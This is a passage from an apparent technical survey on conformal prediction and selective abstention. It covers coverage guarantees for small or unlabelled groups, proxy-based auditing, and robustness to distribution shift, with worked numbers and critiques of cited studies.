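If the calibration data include group membership, the hospital can compute a threshold for each group. It can't tell which threshold applies to a new patient, but it can use the largest one for everyone, which protects every group, as it does when groups overlap. But one group with large errors then widens the prediction sets for everyone.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, use probabilities of membership instead. The method takes its name from a painter of overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles. It replaces the yes-or-no memberships in the regression of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès with

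p_k(x, y) = P(the person belongs to group k | input x, answer y),

and the threshold becomes

t(x, y) = β₁·p₁(x, y) + … + β_K·p_K(x, y).

A calibration patient with a membership probability of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a member. Minimising the pinball loss brings each group's weighted coverage close to 1−α. If the membership probabilities are correct, this weighted coverage equals coverage among the group's actual members, by Bayes' rule. For a new patient, the system checks each possible answer y against a threshold t(x, y) specific to that patient and answer.

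The probabilities of group membership have to depend on the answer as well as the input. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 50 of them belong to a group. Ten patients have long hospital stays, all of them group members, and the prediction sets leave out long stays. Coverage is then 90% overall but 80% in the group. Based on the records alone, every patient has a 50% probability of membership, so the weighted coverage is 90% and doesn't reveal the group's lower coverage. When the probabilities also depend on length of stay, they are 100% for the ten long stays and 40/90 for the rest. The 90 covered patients then count as 40 members and the ten missed patients as 10, so the weighted coverage is 80%, which is correct.

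The answer can also be part of a group's definition, as in "toxic comments that mention women".

The method doesn't need the attribute for new patients, or even for the calibration set if someone supplies the membership probabilities. But estimating those probabilities requires some data that include inputs, answers and membership together. A census that links names to ethnicity isn't enough, because it contains no medical outcomes.

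Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ over calibration samples, coverage in a group of share π differs from a 90% target by at most

(1/π) × [C√(K/n) + K/n + 0.9√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)],

where C is an unspecified constant. With 10,000 calibration examples, a 5% group and δ = 0.05, the last term alone allows an error of 53 percentage points. Reducing that term to 5 points takes about 1.1 million examples. A slower version, which includes the new person in the regression, keeps the much smaller error limit of K/((n+1)π) from Section 4, though only on average over calibration samples.

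Both bounds assume that the membership probabilities are exactly right. If the estimates are off by η on average, the coverage error in the group can grow by up to 0.9η/π. For a 5% group, an average error of one percentage point in the probabilities could therefore lower coverage by 18 points.

The method did much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. One experiment predicted incomes in 31 US states without using the state as an input, with 4,000 calibration examples per state. Kandinsky's coverage deviated less from the target, on average across states, than that of a shared threshold or the largest-threshold rule. Another experiment classified online comments as toxic or not, with 16 groups defined by the true label and the demographic attributes mentioned in the comment. Kandinsky was the most accurate method when groups had more than 500 calibration examples on average, but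 at 250 a separate threshold for each label was better. Its coverage was closest to the target in groups with more than 2,000 examples, so the experiments give little support for using it on very small groups.

### When only a proxy is available

Sometimes no dataset contains inputs, answers and group membership together. For example, one organisation may have patients' records and outcomes, while another has records and ethnicity. The second organisation can use its data to train a proxy, a model that guesses ethnicity from the records. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) shows what the first organisation can conclude about its predicted probabilities if it knows only how often the proxy is wrong.

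Let g be 1 for members of the true group and 0 for everyone else, and let h be the proxy's guess. The proxy's error rate is e = P(g ≠ h). For a reported probability f and an outcome Y, the group's error is |E[g(f−Y)]|, which is the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in the group, multiplied by π. Since g = h + (g−h),

|E[g(f−Y)]| ≤ |E[h(f−Y)]| + |E[(g−h)(f−Y)]|.

The organisation can measure the first term on the right, the error in the proxy group. The second involves only people whom the proxy misclassifies. Since f and Y differ by at most 1, it can't exceed e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it also can't exceed √(e × MSE), where MSE is the system's mean squared error. This gives

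error in the true group ≤ error in the proxy group + min(e, √(e × MSE)).

The same bound holds for the multicalibration error, which adds up the gaps across predicted values.

Suppose a group and its proxy each make up 5% of the population, the proxy is wrong for 2% of people, and the MSE is 0.15. Predictions for the proxy group are off by 4 points on average, which is 0.002 after weighting by group size. The bound is 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022. Dividing by 0.05 to undo the weighting gives 44 points, so predictions for the true group could be off by as much as 44 points on average. For a group with half the population, the same bound would allow an average error of only 4.4 points. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 5 points in the 5% group would require a proxy that misclassifies at most 0.25% of people, even if predictions for the proxy group were perfect.

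Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on two sets of Californian census data and on 127,118 chest X-rays, hiding race, sex or both. They then recalibrated decision trees on the proxy groups. This lowered the guaranteed maximum error from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for fluid around the lungs.

These improvements matter for large groups. But a limit of 0.13 is uninformative for any group that makes up less than 13% of the population, because a group's weighted error can never exceed that share. Recalibration also can't reduce the proxy's own errors. In the income data, the proxy for white women was wrong for 12.2% of people, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.13. The organisation can calculate a separate bound for each group, but for a rare group this helps only if the proxy's error rate is far below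 the group's share.

### Why an accurate proxy can fail a rare group

A proxy that always predicts "not a member" is 95% accurate for a group that makes up 5% of the population, but it identifies no members. The proxy group is empty, so it has no error to measure. With the MSE of 0.15 from the example, the bound is 0.05, or 100 percentage points within the true group. In the income data, the proxy for American Indians was wrong for 0.7% of people. If the group made up 0.7% of the sample, a proxy that always predicted "not a member" would have had the same error rate.

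More useful proxies are also unreliable for rare groups. Suppose a proxy correctly classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members. In a population of 10,000 with a 5% group, it flags 475 of the 500 members and 475 of the 9,500 non-members, so half of the people flagged don't belong. If the system is overconfident by 20 points for members and calibrated for everyone else, an auditor who treats everyone flagged as a member will measure an error of only 10 points. For a 1% group, 16% of those flagged are members, and the measured error falls to about 3 points.

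Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, found this kind of dilution when they guessed race from surnames in data on criminal reoffending. The difference between racial groups in a model's predictions appeared to be 0.02 but was more than 0.10. They propose combining three proxies to estimate each one's error rates and correct the result. This method requires the proxies' errors to be independent among people of the same race.

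That assumption is hard to meet with names and addresses. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) examines a widely used method that treats surname and location as independent within each racial group. They often aren't. For example, Asian surnames are frequently Korean in Fort Lee, New Jersey, but much more likely to be Chinese across the river in Manhattan. On voter records from Florida and North Carolina, which include race, the method had poor relative accuracy for small groups. Its errors within a group also tended to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in a larger sample.

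Anyone relying on a proxy for a rare group should ask what share of the people it flags are members and what share of members it flags. Measuring either share requires a sample of people whose membership is known. If that sample also records their outcomes, an auditor can check the group directly, without the proxy.

### Groups that nobody has thought of

When nobody can name a group, a method can still look for people whose predictions tend to have similar errors. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024) gives a simple example in which the errors depend only on whether an input is positive or negative. With a separate threshold for each sign, coverage is correct at every input. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that scores come from a mixture of a few clusters, such as urban and rural voters. It gives more weight to calibration examples whose cluster probabilities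 resemble those of the new case. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to estimate where the first is reliable, then calibrates on groups defined by that estimate. This protects people the second model identifies as difficult cases, but not a group it misclassifies as easy.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) lets each person belong partly to several learned groups. The method has four steps.

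1. On training data, learn a few typical score distributions F₁ to F_K (three to six in the main experiments).
2. Train a network that gives each input x a weight w_k(x) for each distribution. The network draws several random descriptions of the input and averages the resulting weights, which is why the grouping is called stochastic.
3. Convert each calibration score s into an estimated percentile, V = w₁(x)F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)F_K(s).
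4. Run split conformal prediction on these percentiles instead of the raw scores.

A score of 0.4 might be at the 95th percentile for an easy type of patient but only at the 70th for a difficult type. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, the system excludes an answer with that score for the easy patient and includes it for the difficult one.

If the estimated percentiles were exactly right, 90% of the true answers would fall below the 90th percentile at every input, and therefore in every group defined by inputs. When they aren't, Zhong, Tai and colleagues prove that

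coverage in group G ≥ 1−α−Δ_G,

where Δ_G is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of V in the group and in the whole population. If the estimated percentile is within ε of the truth for every input and score, then Δ_G is at most 2ε. Each of the two cumulative curves is then within ε of the ideal one, so they are within 2ε of each other.

Nobody knows Δ_G or ε. Measuring Δ_G requires labelled members of the group, and limiting ε for every input would require a smoothness assumption like those discussed in Section 2. Without such an assumption, only marginal coverage is guaranteed. That guarantee holds even if the network has learned nothing useful, because the method fixes the conversion to percentiles before calibration and applies it to both calibration examples and new cases. The ranks of the percentiles are therefore as exchangeable as the ranks of the original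 scores.

The table shows the average distance between group coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points. The third column shows results for the method of Xu and colleagues, which searches for the group with the lowest coverage.

| Data | Shared threshold | Search for worst group | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnoses | 14.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Nursery-school applications | 20.4 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
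| Delays before intensive care | 27.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Skin lesion images | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The prediction sets were also small, so wider sets don't explain the improvement. But some results for the shared threshold are implausible. On the nursery data, its overall coverage averaged 84% and fell to 48% with the smallest sample, although split conformal prediction guarantees at least 90% for exchangeable data. On the intensive-care data, its coverage varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, compared with 0.07 for stochastic grouping. Both methods set one threshold from the same amount of calibration data, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Either the data weren't exchangeable or the implementation had an error.

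The shared threshold behaved as expected on the skin images and chest X-rays. Stochastic grouping improved results modestly on the skin images and hardly at all on the chest X-rays. On the nursery data, where the team had deliberately made one group rare and its labels noisy, the average group was still 11.8 points from the target.

### What remains for a group that no feature predicts

Some groups can't be identified from any recorded input. If membership is also unrelated to the answers, the group resembles a random sample of the population and has the same coverage. Coverage can be lower for a group whose members have the same recorded inputs as other people but different outcomes, such as carriers of an unrecorded gene variant who react badly to a drug. Even perfect percentiles at each input would ensure only that 90% of all patients with the same records are covered, and the carriers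 could make up most of the other 10%.

The general fallback of running at marginal coverage 1−απ (Section 2) still works for an unlabelled group, because it doesn't depend on what defines the group. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in any unknown group with a 1% share requires 99.9% marginal coverage, and the threshold for that is finite only with at least 999 calibration examples.

The corresponding limit for probabilities is weaker. The average prediction in a group of share π can be off by at most √(MSE/π). Keeping this limit to 10 percentage points for a 5% group requires an MSE of at most 0.0005, which is possible only if the outcomes are almost perfectly predictable.

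A hospital can guarantee coverage for a group after identifying only a few of its members. If it knows that nine randomly sampled calibration patients carry the variant, it can use the largest of their scores as a minimum threshold for everyone. This guarantees 90% coverage for carriers, on average over calibration samples, even if nobody knows which new patients are carriers.

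## Abstaining without failing small groups

When a group's prediction sets are too large to use, a system can abstain instead, which researchers call selective prediction. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

P(answer is wrong | the system answers).

*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) treats abstaining on a yes-or-no question as returning the prediction set {yes, no}. When there are more than two possible answers, a set that leaves some of them out still tells the user more than an abstention.

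A limit on selective risk is a different promise from coverage. Suppose a hospital computes prediction sets with 90% coverage for 1,000 patients and acts only on the 200 sets that contain a single diagnosis. About 100 of the 1,000 sets may miss the truth. If all the misses fall among the 200, half of the diagnoses that the hospital acts on are wrong. A 10% limit on selective risk would allow only about 20 wrong diagnoses. If each abstention counts as a set containing every answer, then

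coverage = 1 − answer rate × selective risk,

so a system with a 20% answer rate and a 10% selective risk has 98% coverage. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, argue that selective risk is the right target for question answering, where a system usually has to give one answer or none.

### Choosing when to answer

Most systems abstain when a confidence score is below a threshold. An engineer can choose the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound, the one-sided version of Section 3's interval for checking coverage.

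1. Run the system on the calibration set, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the n examples that the system would answer and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate U at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have probability δ, by solving P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ. The true selective risk is at most U with confidence 1−δ.
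4. Use the threshold with the highest answer rate for which U is at most α. If there is none, always abstain.

With 100 answers and δ = 0.05, U is 8.9% for four errors and 10.2% for five, so a threshold can have at most four errors and still meet a 10% limit. If there are no errors, 29 answers are enough to meet it, as for the tolerance limit in Section 3.

Step 3 is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. An engineer who tries many thresholds may pick one that passed by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem therefore divides δ by the number of candidates, although their printed algorithm uses the full δ. With 100 candidates, the minimum number of error-free answers rises from 29 to 73.

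Another solution is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can go wrong only by passing the first threshold whose true risk is above α. That is a single test, so it can use the full δ. But the model must answer at least 29 examples at the strictest threshold, or the procedure stops immediately.

### Answer rates in each group

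A system that never answers makes no errors, so it meets any limit on selective risk. A system can also meet the limit in one group by never answering members of that group. Reports of selective risk by group should therefore include answer rates by group.

Low answer rates also hide errors. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and the system answers 30% of its members' questions and 80% of everyone else's. The group then receives only 4% of all answers. Even if all the group's answers were wrong, they would add just 4 percentage points to the overall selective risk, which could still be below 10%.

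*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. It proposes instead basing predictions for a small subgroup on the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This raises the answer rate but relies on the small subgroup resembling the broader ones. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines uneven abstention across groups that share one threshold, in models that process both images and text.

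### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention often doesn't help the worst-served group most, even though that group has the most errors to avoid. They used five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. For example, many patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest drain, so a model may learn to look for the drain and miss patients who haven't yet been treated.

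The team formed a group for each combination of true answer and cue, then raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the answer rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Rises and falls |
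| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Chest drain or other device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, reducing the overall answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group.

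Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes all cases with margins between −1 and 1. Accuracy then depends on how many cases remain on each side. The table shows three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

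| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Answer rate at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, confident answers are wrong more often than hesitant ones, so withholding the hesitant ones lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that when a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold raises accuracy if the model is right at least half the time without abstaining, and lowers it otherwise. On CelebA, the model was right less than half the time in the worst group. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, because the worst group's margins there weren't symmetric.

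In the first two rows, abstention helps both groups, but the gap between them still widens from 24 to 27 points. To test for this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group. Shah, Bu and colleagues showed in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria* (2022) that numerical predictions for a minority can also get worse as a system abstains more.

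Separate thresholds can't easily fix this, because the groups depend on the true answer, which nobody knows for a new case. Jones and colleagues instead retrained the models to minimise the highest loss in any group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. This made accuracy much more similar across groups before any abstention. Raising the threshold then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data. The team chose datasets with known misleading cues, so the results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

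### Abstaining well within every group

Casacuberta and Kanade start from calibrated probabilities. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining, a system should abstain when its probability of "yes" is between 10% and 90%, because either answer would then have an expected penalty above 0.1. They prove that a single multicalibrated predictor can do nearly as well as the best abstaining rule from a chosen class, such as small decision trees, for many different penalties by changing only the cut-offs. They call such a predictor a selective omnipredictor.

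In a test on 10,000 synthetic examples with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the predictor answered 53% of cases, with an average loss of 0.139. A decision tree trained for the same penalty answered 4%, with an average loss of 0.194. The tree was a weak baseline, since always abstaining would have given an average loss of 0.2.

A second method aims to keep wrong answers to about ε of all cases without abstaining much more often in any group than the best rule for that group. The best rule is the one that abstains least in the group, among rules in the chosen class that never give a wrong answer. The method needs a predictor that is calibrated over the whole population and multiaccurate for every combination of a group and a rule in the class. It answers "no" if the predicted probability of "yes" is at most ε, answers "yes" if it is at least 1−ε, and otherwise abstains.

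Suppose a rule identifies some diabetics who always have the outcome. Multiaccuracy keeps the average prediction for them close to 100%. Since no prediction can exceed 100%, few of them can have predictions much lower than that. The method allows their shortfalls from 100% to add up to at most ε²/8 times the population size. Each of them with a prediction below 1−ε adds more than ε to this sum, so such people make up at most ε/8 of the population. The system therefore answers for nearly everyone the rule identifies. Calibration keeps its answers accurate, because the outcome nearly always occurs among people with predictions close to 100%.

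The guarantee is weak for small groups. In a group of share π, the system can abstain up to ε/π more often than the best rule that never errs, and guaranteed coverage is only 1−ε/π if abstentions count as {yes, no}. With ε = 0.01, a 5% group could see up to 20 points more abstention and is guaranteed only 80% coverage, while a 1% group has no guarantee. The limit on abstention is also easy to meet when outcomes are hard to predict. If no rule can be certain about anyone, the best rule always abstains, and the system may do the same.

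### Thresholds for a tree of groups

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group, or node, in a tree. The root contains all questions, its branches might be subjects, and the leaves might be difficulty levels within a subject.

1. Drop nodes with fewer than 30 calibration examples, and divide δ by the number of nodes left. With five nodes and δ = 0.05, each gets 0.01.
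2. Start with the leaves. In each one, try 100 thresholds and keep the one with the highest answer rate whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. If none passes, the leaf has no threshold.
3. Remove the calibration examples that the leaves would answer, and calibrate each parent on the rest. Continue up to the root.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of its leaf, then its parent's, and so on. Answer as soon as one accepts the question, and abstain if none does.

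Step 3 is needed because a parent handles only the questions that its leaves did not answer, and these tend to be harder than average. A threshold calibrated on all the parent's questions would be too permissive.

Dividing δ ensures that the limits hold for all nodes at once, but each node's limit applies only to the answers that node's threshold accepts. If a hard question passes to the root, the relevant limit is an average over the leftover questions from every group. A group too small to have its own threshold gets only this average protection.

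### Tests on language models

Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. In each of 500 trials, they calibrated on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The leaves were three difficulty levels, defined by the model's own confidence. In the table, a violation is a trial in which more than 10% of all answers to the test questions were wrong.

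| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Violations | Answer rate, tree | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The tree eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama but lowered their answer rates by 37 and 22 percentage points. Zero violations in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The hard questions probably account for many of the lost answers. In a separate test, calibrating on hard questions alone produced no answers, because the models' error rate on them was too high.

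Salem and colleagues attribute the 9–11% violations with one threshold to the small calibration sample, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely explanation is that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the number they tried. They also counted errors on a limited number of test questions, so a system with a true risk just below 10% can have a measured risk above the limit by chance.

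The largest failure came from changing the mix of questions. Calibration used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. One shared threshold then violated the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels, without a tree, reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. When the team defined difficulty by another model's confidence, one shared threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials. If every group's selective risk is at most 10%, the risk in any mixture of the groups is also at most 10%, as long as the mix of questions within each group stays the same.

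The 47% and the tree's 0% therefore come from different tests, and both concern errors over all answers, not in the worst group. In another comparison, the worst difficulty group's error rate exceeded 10% in 1–2% of trials with the tree for Qwen and Llama, whether or not the mix changed. One shared threshold did equally well once the team made it strict enough to match the tree's answer rate, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The tree's practical advantage is that it finds a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the matched threshold required knowing the tree's answer rate on the test questions.

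On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time without abstention, and the tree made them abstain on every question. Llama answered 2.7% of questions, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

### The proof and the smallest group

Salem and colleagues' main proof covers a version that calibrates each level of the tree on a separate part of the data, but their main tests use a version that calibrates every level on all the data. In the tested version, the same examples determine both the leaf thresholds and which questions are left for the parent, so those questions are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

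For this version, the proven upper bound on the failure probability is δ plus the number of nodes times a slack. The slack is the chance that adding the new question to the calibration data would change whether the system answers it. The team estimated the slack at less than 0.5% on average, which gives a bound of about 7.5% for five nodes and δ = 0.05. But the largest estimate on ARC Challenge was 34%, which gives 0.05 + 5 × 0.34 = 1.75. That bound is meaningless because no probability can exceed 1.

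Splitting the data lowered the answer rate on ARC Challenge by only 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, so it seems worth doing when someone has to vouch for the result. But even the proof for the split version doesn't account for trying 100 thresholds.

The minimum of 30 examples per node is also too low. With five nodes, a threshold that makes no errors on n answered examples passes only if 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which requires n to be at least 44. Thirty error-free answers give an upper bound of 14.2% on the error rate. With one error, the minimum rises to 64. The table shows how the requirement grows. Its last row assumes 57 subjects with three difficulty levels each.

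| Nodes | Candidate thresholds corrected for | Error-free answers needed per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 |
| 5 | 1 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 | 88 |
| 229 | 100 | 124 |

Only answered examples count, so a group needs more labels if the system abstains on some of its members. Finding 44 members of a group that makes up 1% of the data takes about 4,400 random draws. Splitting the data across three levels triples that number.

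### When labels come in clusters

All these numbers depend on the assumption that examples are independent. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested this assumption on 13,859 values, such as prices, that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were right. Gurram grouped the values by how clearly each could be matched to a place on the receipt, then set a threshold for each group, meant to keep selective risk at or below 10%.

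Treating every value as independent gave an answer rate of 17%. But errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, so the calibration sample's effective size was only about half its nominal size. A stricter method that treated each receipt as one example and limited the average error rate per receipt had an answer rate of 6%.

Reusing data caused a larger problem. When Gurram trained a flexible confidence score on the same values used to choose a shared threshold, selective risk averaged 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of trials. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced the risk to 9.2%.

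Group thresholds allowed more answers than a shared one on these receipts, but the advantage disappeared with two other language models. On easier documents, the shared threshold did better. Gurram concludes that group thresholds help mainly when a shared threshold can't meet the limit.

Clustering can be severe in a rare group because its labels may come from only a few patients or documents. If clustering halves the effective sample size, as it did here, the group needs about 88 error-free answers instead of 44.

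## When deployment data differ from calibration data

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration examples. This assumption can fail when a hospital calibrates a system on last year's patients and uses it on this year's, or buys one that another hospital calibrated. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what stays the same between the calibration data (the source) and the deployment data (the target). In the table, X is the input and Y is the true answer.

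| Kind of shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(Y given X) | How common each input is | New patients are older, but people with the same records have the same risks |
| Group-mix shift | Everything within each known group | The groups' shares | A survey reached too few rural schools |
| Label shift | P(X given Y) | How common each answer is | Flu looks the same in winter but is more common |
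| Unrestricted shift | Nothing | Possibly everything | A new scanner and a new variant of a disease arrive together |

Group-mix shift is a special case of covariate shift if the input includes the group. Unlabelled target data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in P(Y | X).

### When only the inputs change

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method for covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. It needs a weight for each input:

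w(x) = (frequency of x in the target data) / (frequency of x in the source data).

The proof adapts the rank argument from Section 1. Suppose we see the records and scores of n calibration patients and one new patient, without knowing who is new. If all n+1 came from one population, each would be the new patient with probability 1/(n+1). Under covariate shift, the probability of drawing these people with patient i as the new one is the probability of drawing them all from the source, multiplied by w(xᵢ). P(Y given X) is the same in both populations, so it cancels out. Therefore

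P(patient i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

A patient with weight 10 is ten times as likely to be the new one as a patient with weight 1. To find the threshold, the method adds up the weights of the calibration scores, from the smallest score up, until the sum reaches 1−α of the total weight, which includes the new patient's. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary threshold.

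If the new patient's weight is more than α of the total, the calibration weights sum to less than 1−α, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set is uninformative. At the 90% level, the calibration weights must therefore sum to at least nine times the new patient's weight. With equal weights, this is the minimum of nine labels from Section 3. An input that never occurs in the source data has infinite weight, so its prediction set is always uninformative.

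If the weights are exactly right, the method guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1−α in the target population. But a few examples with large weights can dominate the threshold. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 calibration patients have weight 1, and the other 20, who belong to a rare group, have weight 10. The effective sample size is 1,180²/2,980, or about 467. By this measure, the weighted threshold is about as stable as one computed from 467 equally weighted examples.

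Weighting makes each of the rare group's only 20 examples count for more but adds no information about the group. The guarantee also doesn't cover the group separately. The group makes up 2% of the source population and 200/1,180, or 17%, of the target population, so by the α/π rule its miss rate could be as high as 59% while marginal coverage is 90%. A threshold calibrated on the 20 examples alone would guarantee 90% coverage in the group, and it would need no weights because all 20 have the same weight.

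In practice, an engineer has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a bound by Lei and Candès (2021) on the resulting loss of coverage. If the true weights w and the estimated weights ŵ both average 1 over the source data, marginal coverage is at least

1−α − (average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)|)/2.

Suppose the engineer in the example estimates the rare group's weight as 5 instead of 10. The method then treats the group as 9.3% of the target population instead of 16.9%, and guaranteed coverage falls by the difference, 7.7 percentage points.

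### Keeping coverage by not answering

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. It tested each method without shift, under a mild shift where source and target inputs overlapped, and under a severe shift. On five datasets, the severe shift required predictions beyond the range of the source data, such as the strength of concrete older than any in that data. On the other two, the severe shift changed how the answers depended on the inputs.

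Eleven of the twelve methods always returned a finite interval, and their average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% under severe shift. The twelfth, a weighted conformal method, could abstain by returning an infinite interval. The table shows its results.

| Dataset | Effective sample size, mild shift | Answer rate, mild shift | Answer rate, severe shift | Coverage when it answered, severe shift |
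|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 74% | 3% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 46% | 0% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 100% | 5% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 24% | 0% | – |
| Naval turbine | 130 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Aircraft engines | 203 | 99% | 63% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 100% | 32% | 95% |

Weighting improved coverage under mild shift. On the six datasets where the team knew the correct weights, coverage in the worst subgroup averaged 92% of answered cases, compared with 83% for an unweighted version that always answered. The weighted method abstained mostly where the effective sample size was small. Its abstention rate was 28% with exact weights and 26% with inexact weights, so the abstentions came from a shortage of relevant examples, not errors in the weights.

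Under severe shift, the average answer rate was only 15%. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, abstaining was the right response, because the calibration data contained no information about the target region. But on the concrete data, the method answered only about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the true value in 67% of them. Coverage over all the concrete cases was still 99%, because under the theorem, infinite intervals count as covering the truth.

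In one dataset, the aircraft engines had developed a new type of fault. In the other, the air-quality sensor's readings had moved from autumn into winter. Both changes affected P(Y given X), and reweighting the inputs can't correct for that. Coverage stayed near 95% on both datasets, but no theorem guaranteed that it would.

The engine data also show that calibration and deployment data can differ without any change in the population. When the team calibrated on measurements from engines that the model had trained on, an unweighted conformal method covered 90% of measurements from new engines, but only 78% in the subgroup with the lowest coverage. Calibrating on separate engines raised these figures to 96% and 90%.

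### Requiring a minimum answer rate

An organisation that needs a system to answer at least half of all questions can't accept one that abstains on 85% of them. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied how much data is needed under covariate shift to certify both a selective risk of at most α and an answer rate of at least β.

Let β* be the highest answer rate that is possible with a selective risk of α. The room to spare is s = β*−β. If the weights are known, and leaving out constants and logarithms, certification takes about

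β/(κs)² labelled source examples and β/s² unlabelled target examples.

Here κ is the margin by which the error rate exceeds α on the riskiest questions the system would answer at the rate β*. With β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, the formulas give 5,000 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples. Halving s quadruples both numbers.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify every system that meets the requirements, however much data it has. Their practical version therefore assumes that the weights are constant within cells the user defines in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with exact weights certified 583 and the practical version only 8. Neither certified a system that broke the limits. In a test on real data that shifted from one question-answering dataset (SQuAD) to another (NewsQA), the procedure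 did not certify the system. A later analysis suggested that the system couldn't reach the required answer rate at the permitted risk.

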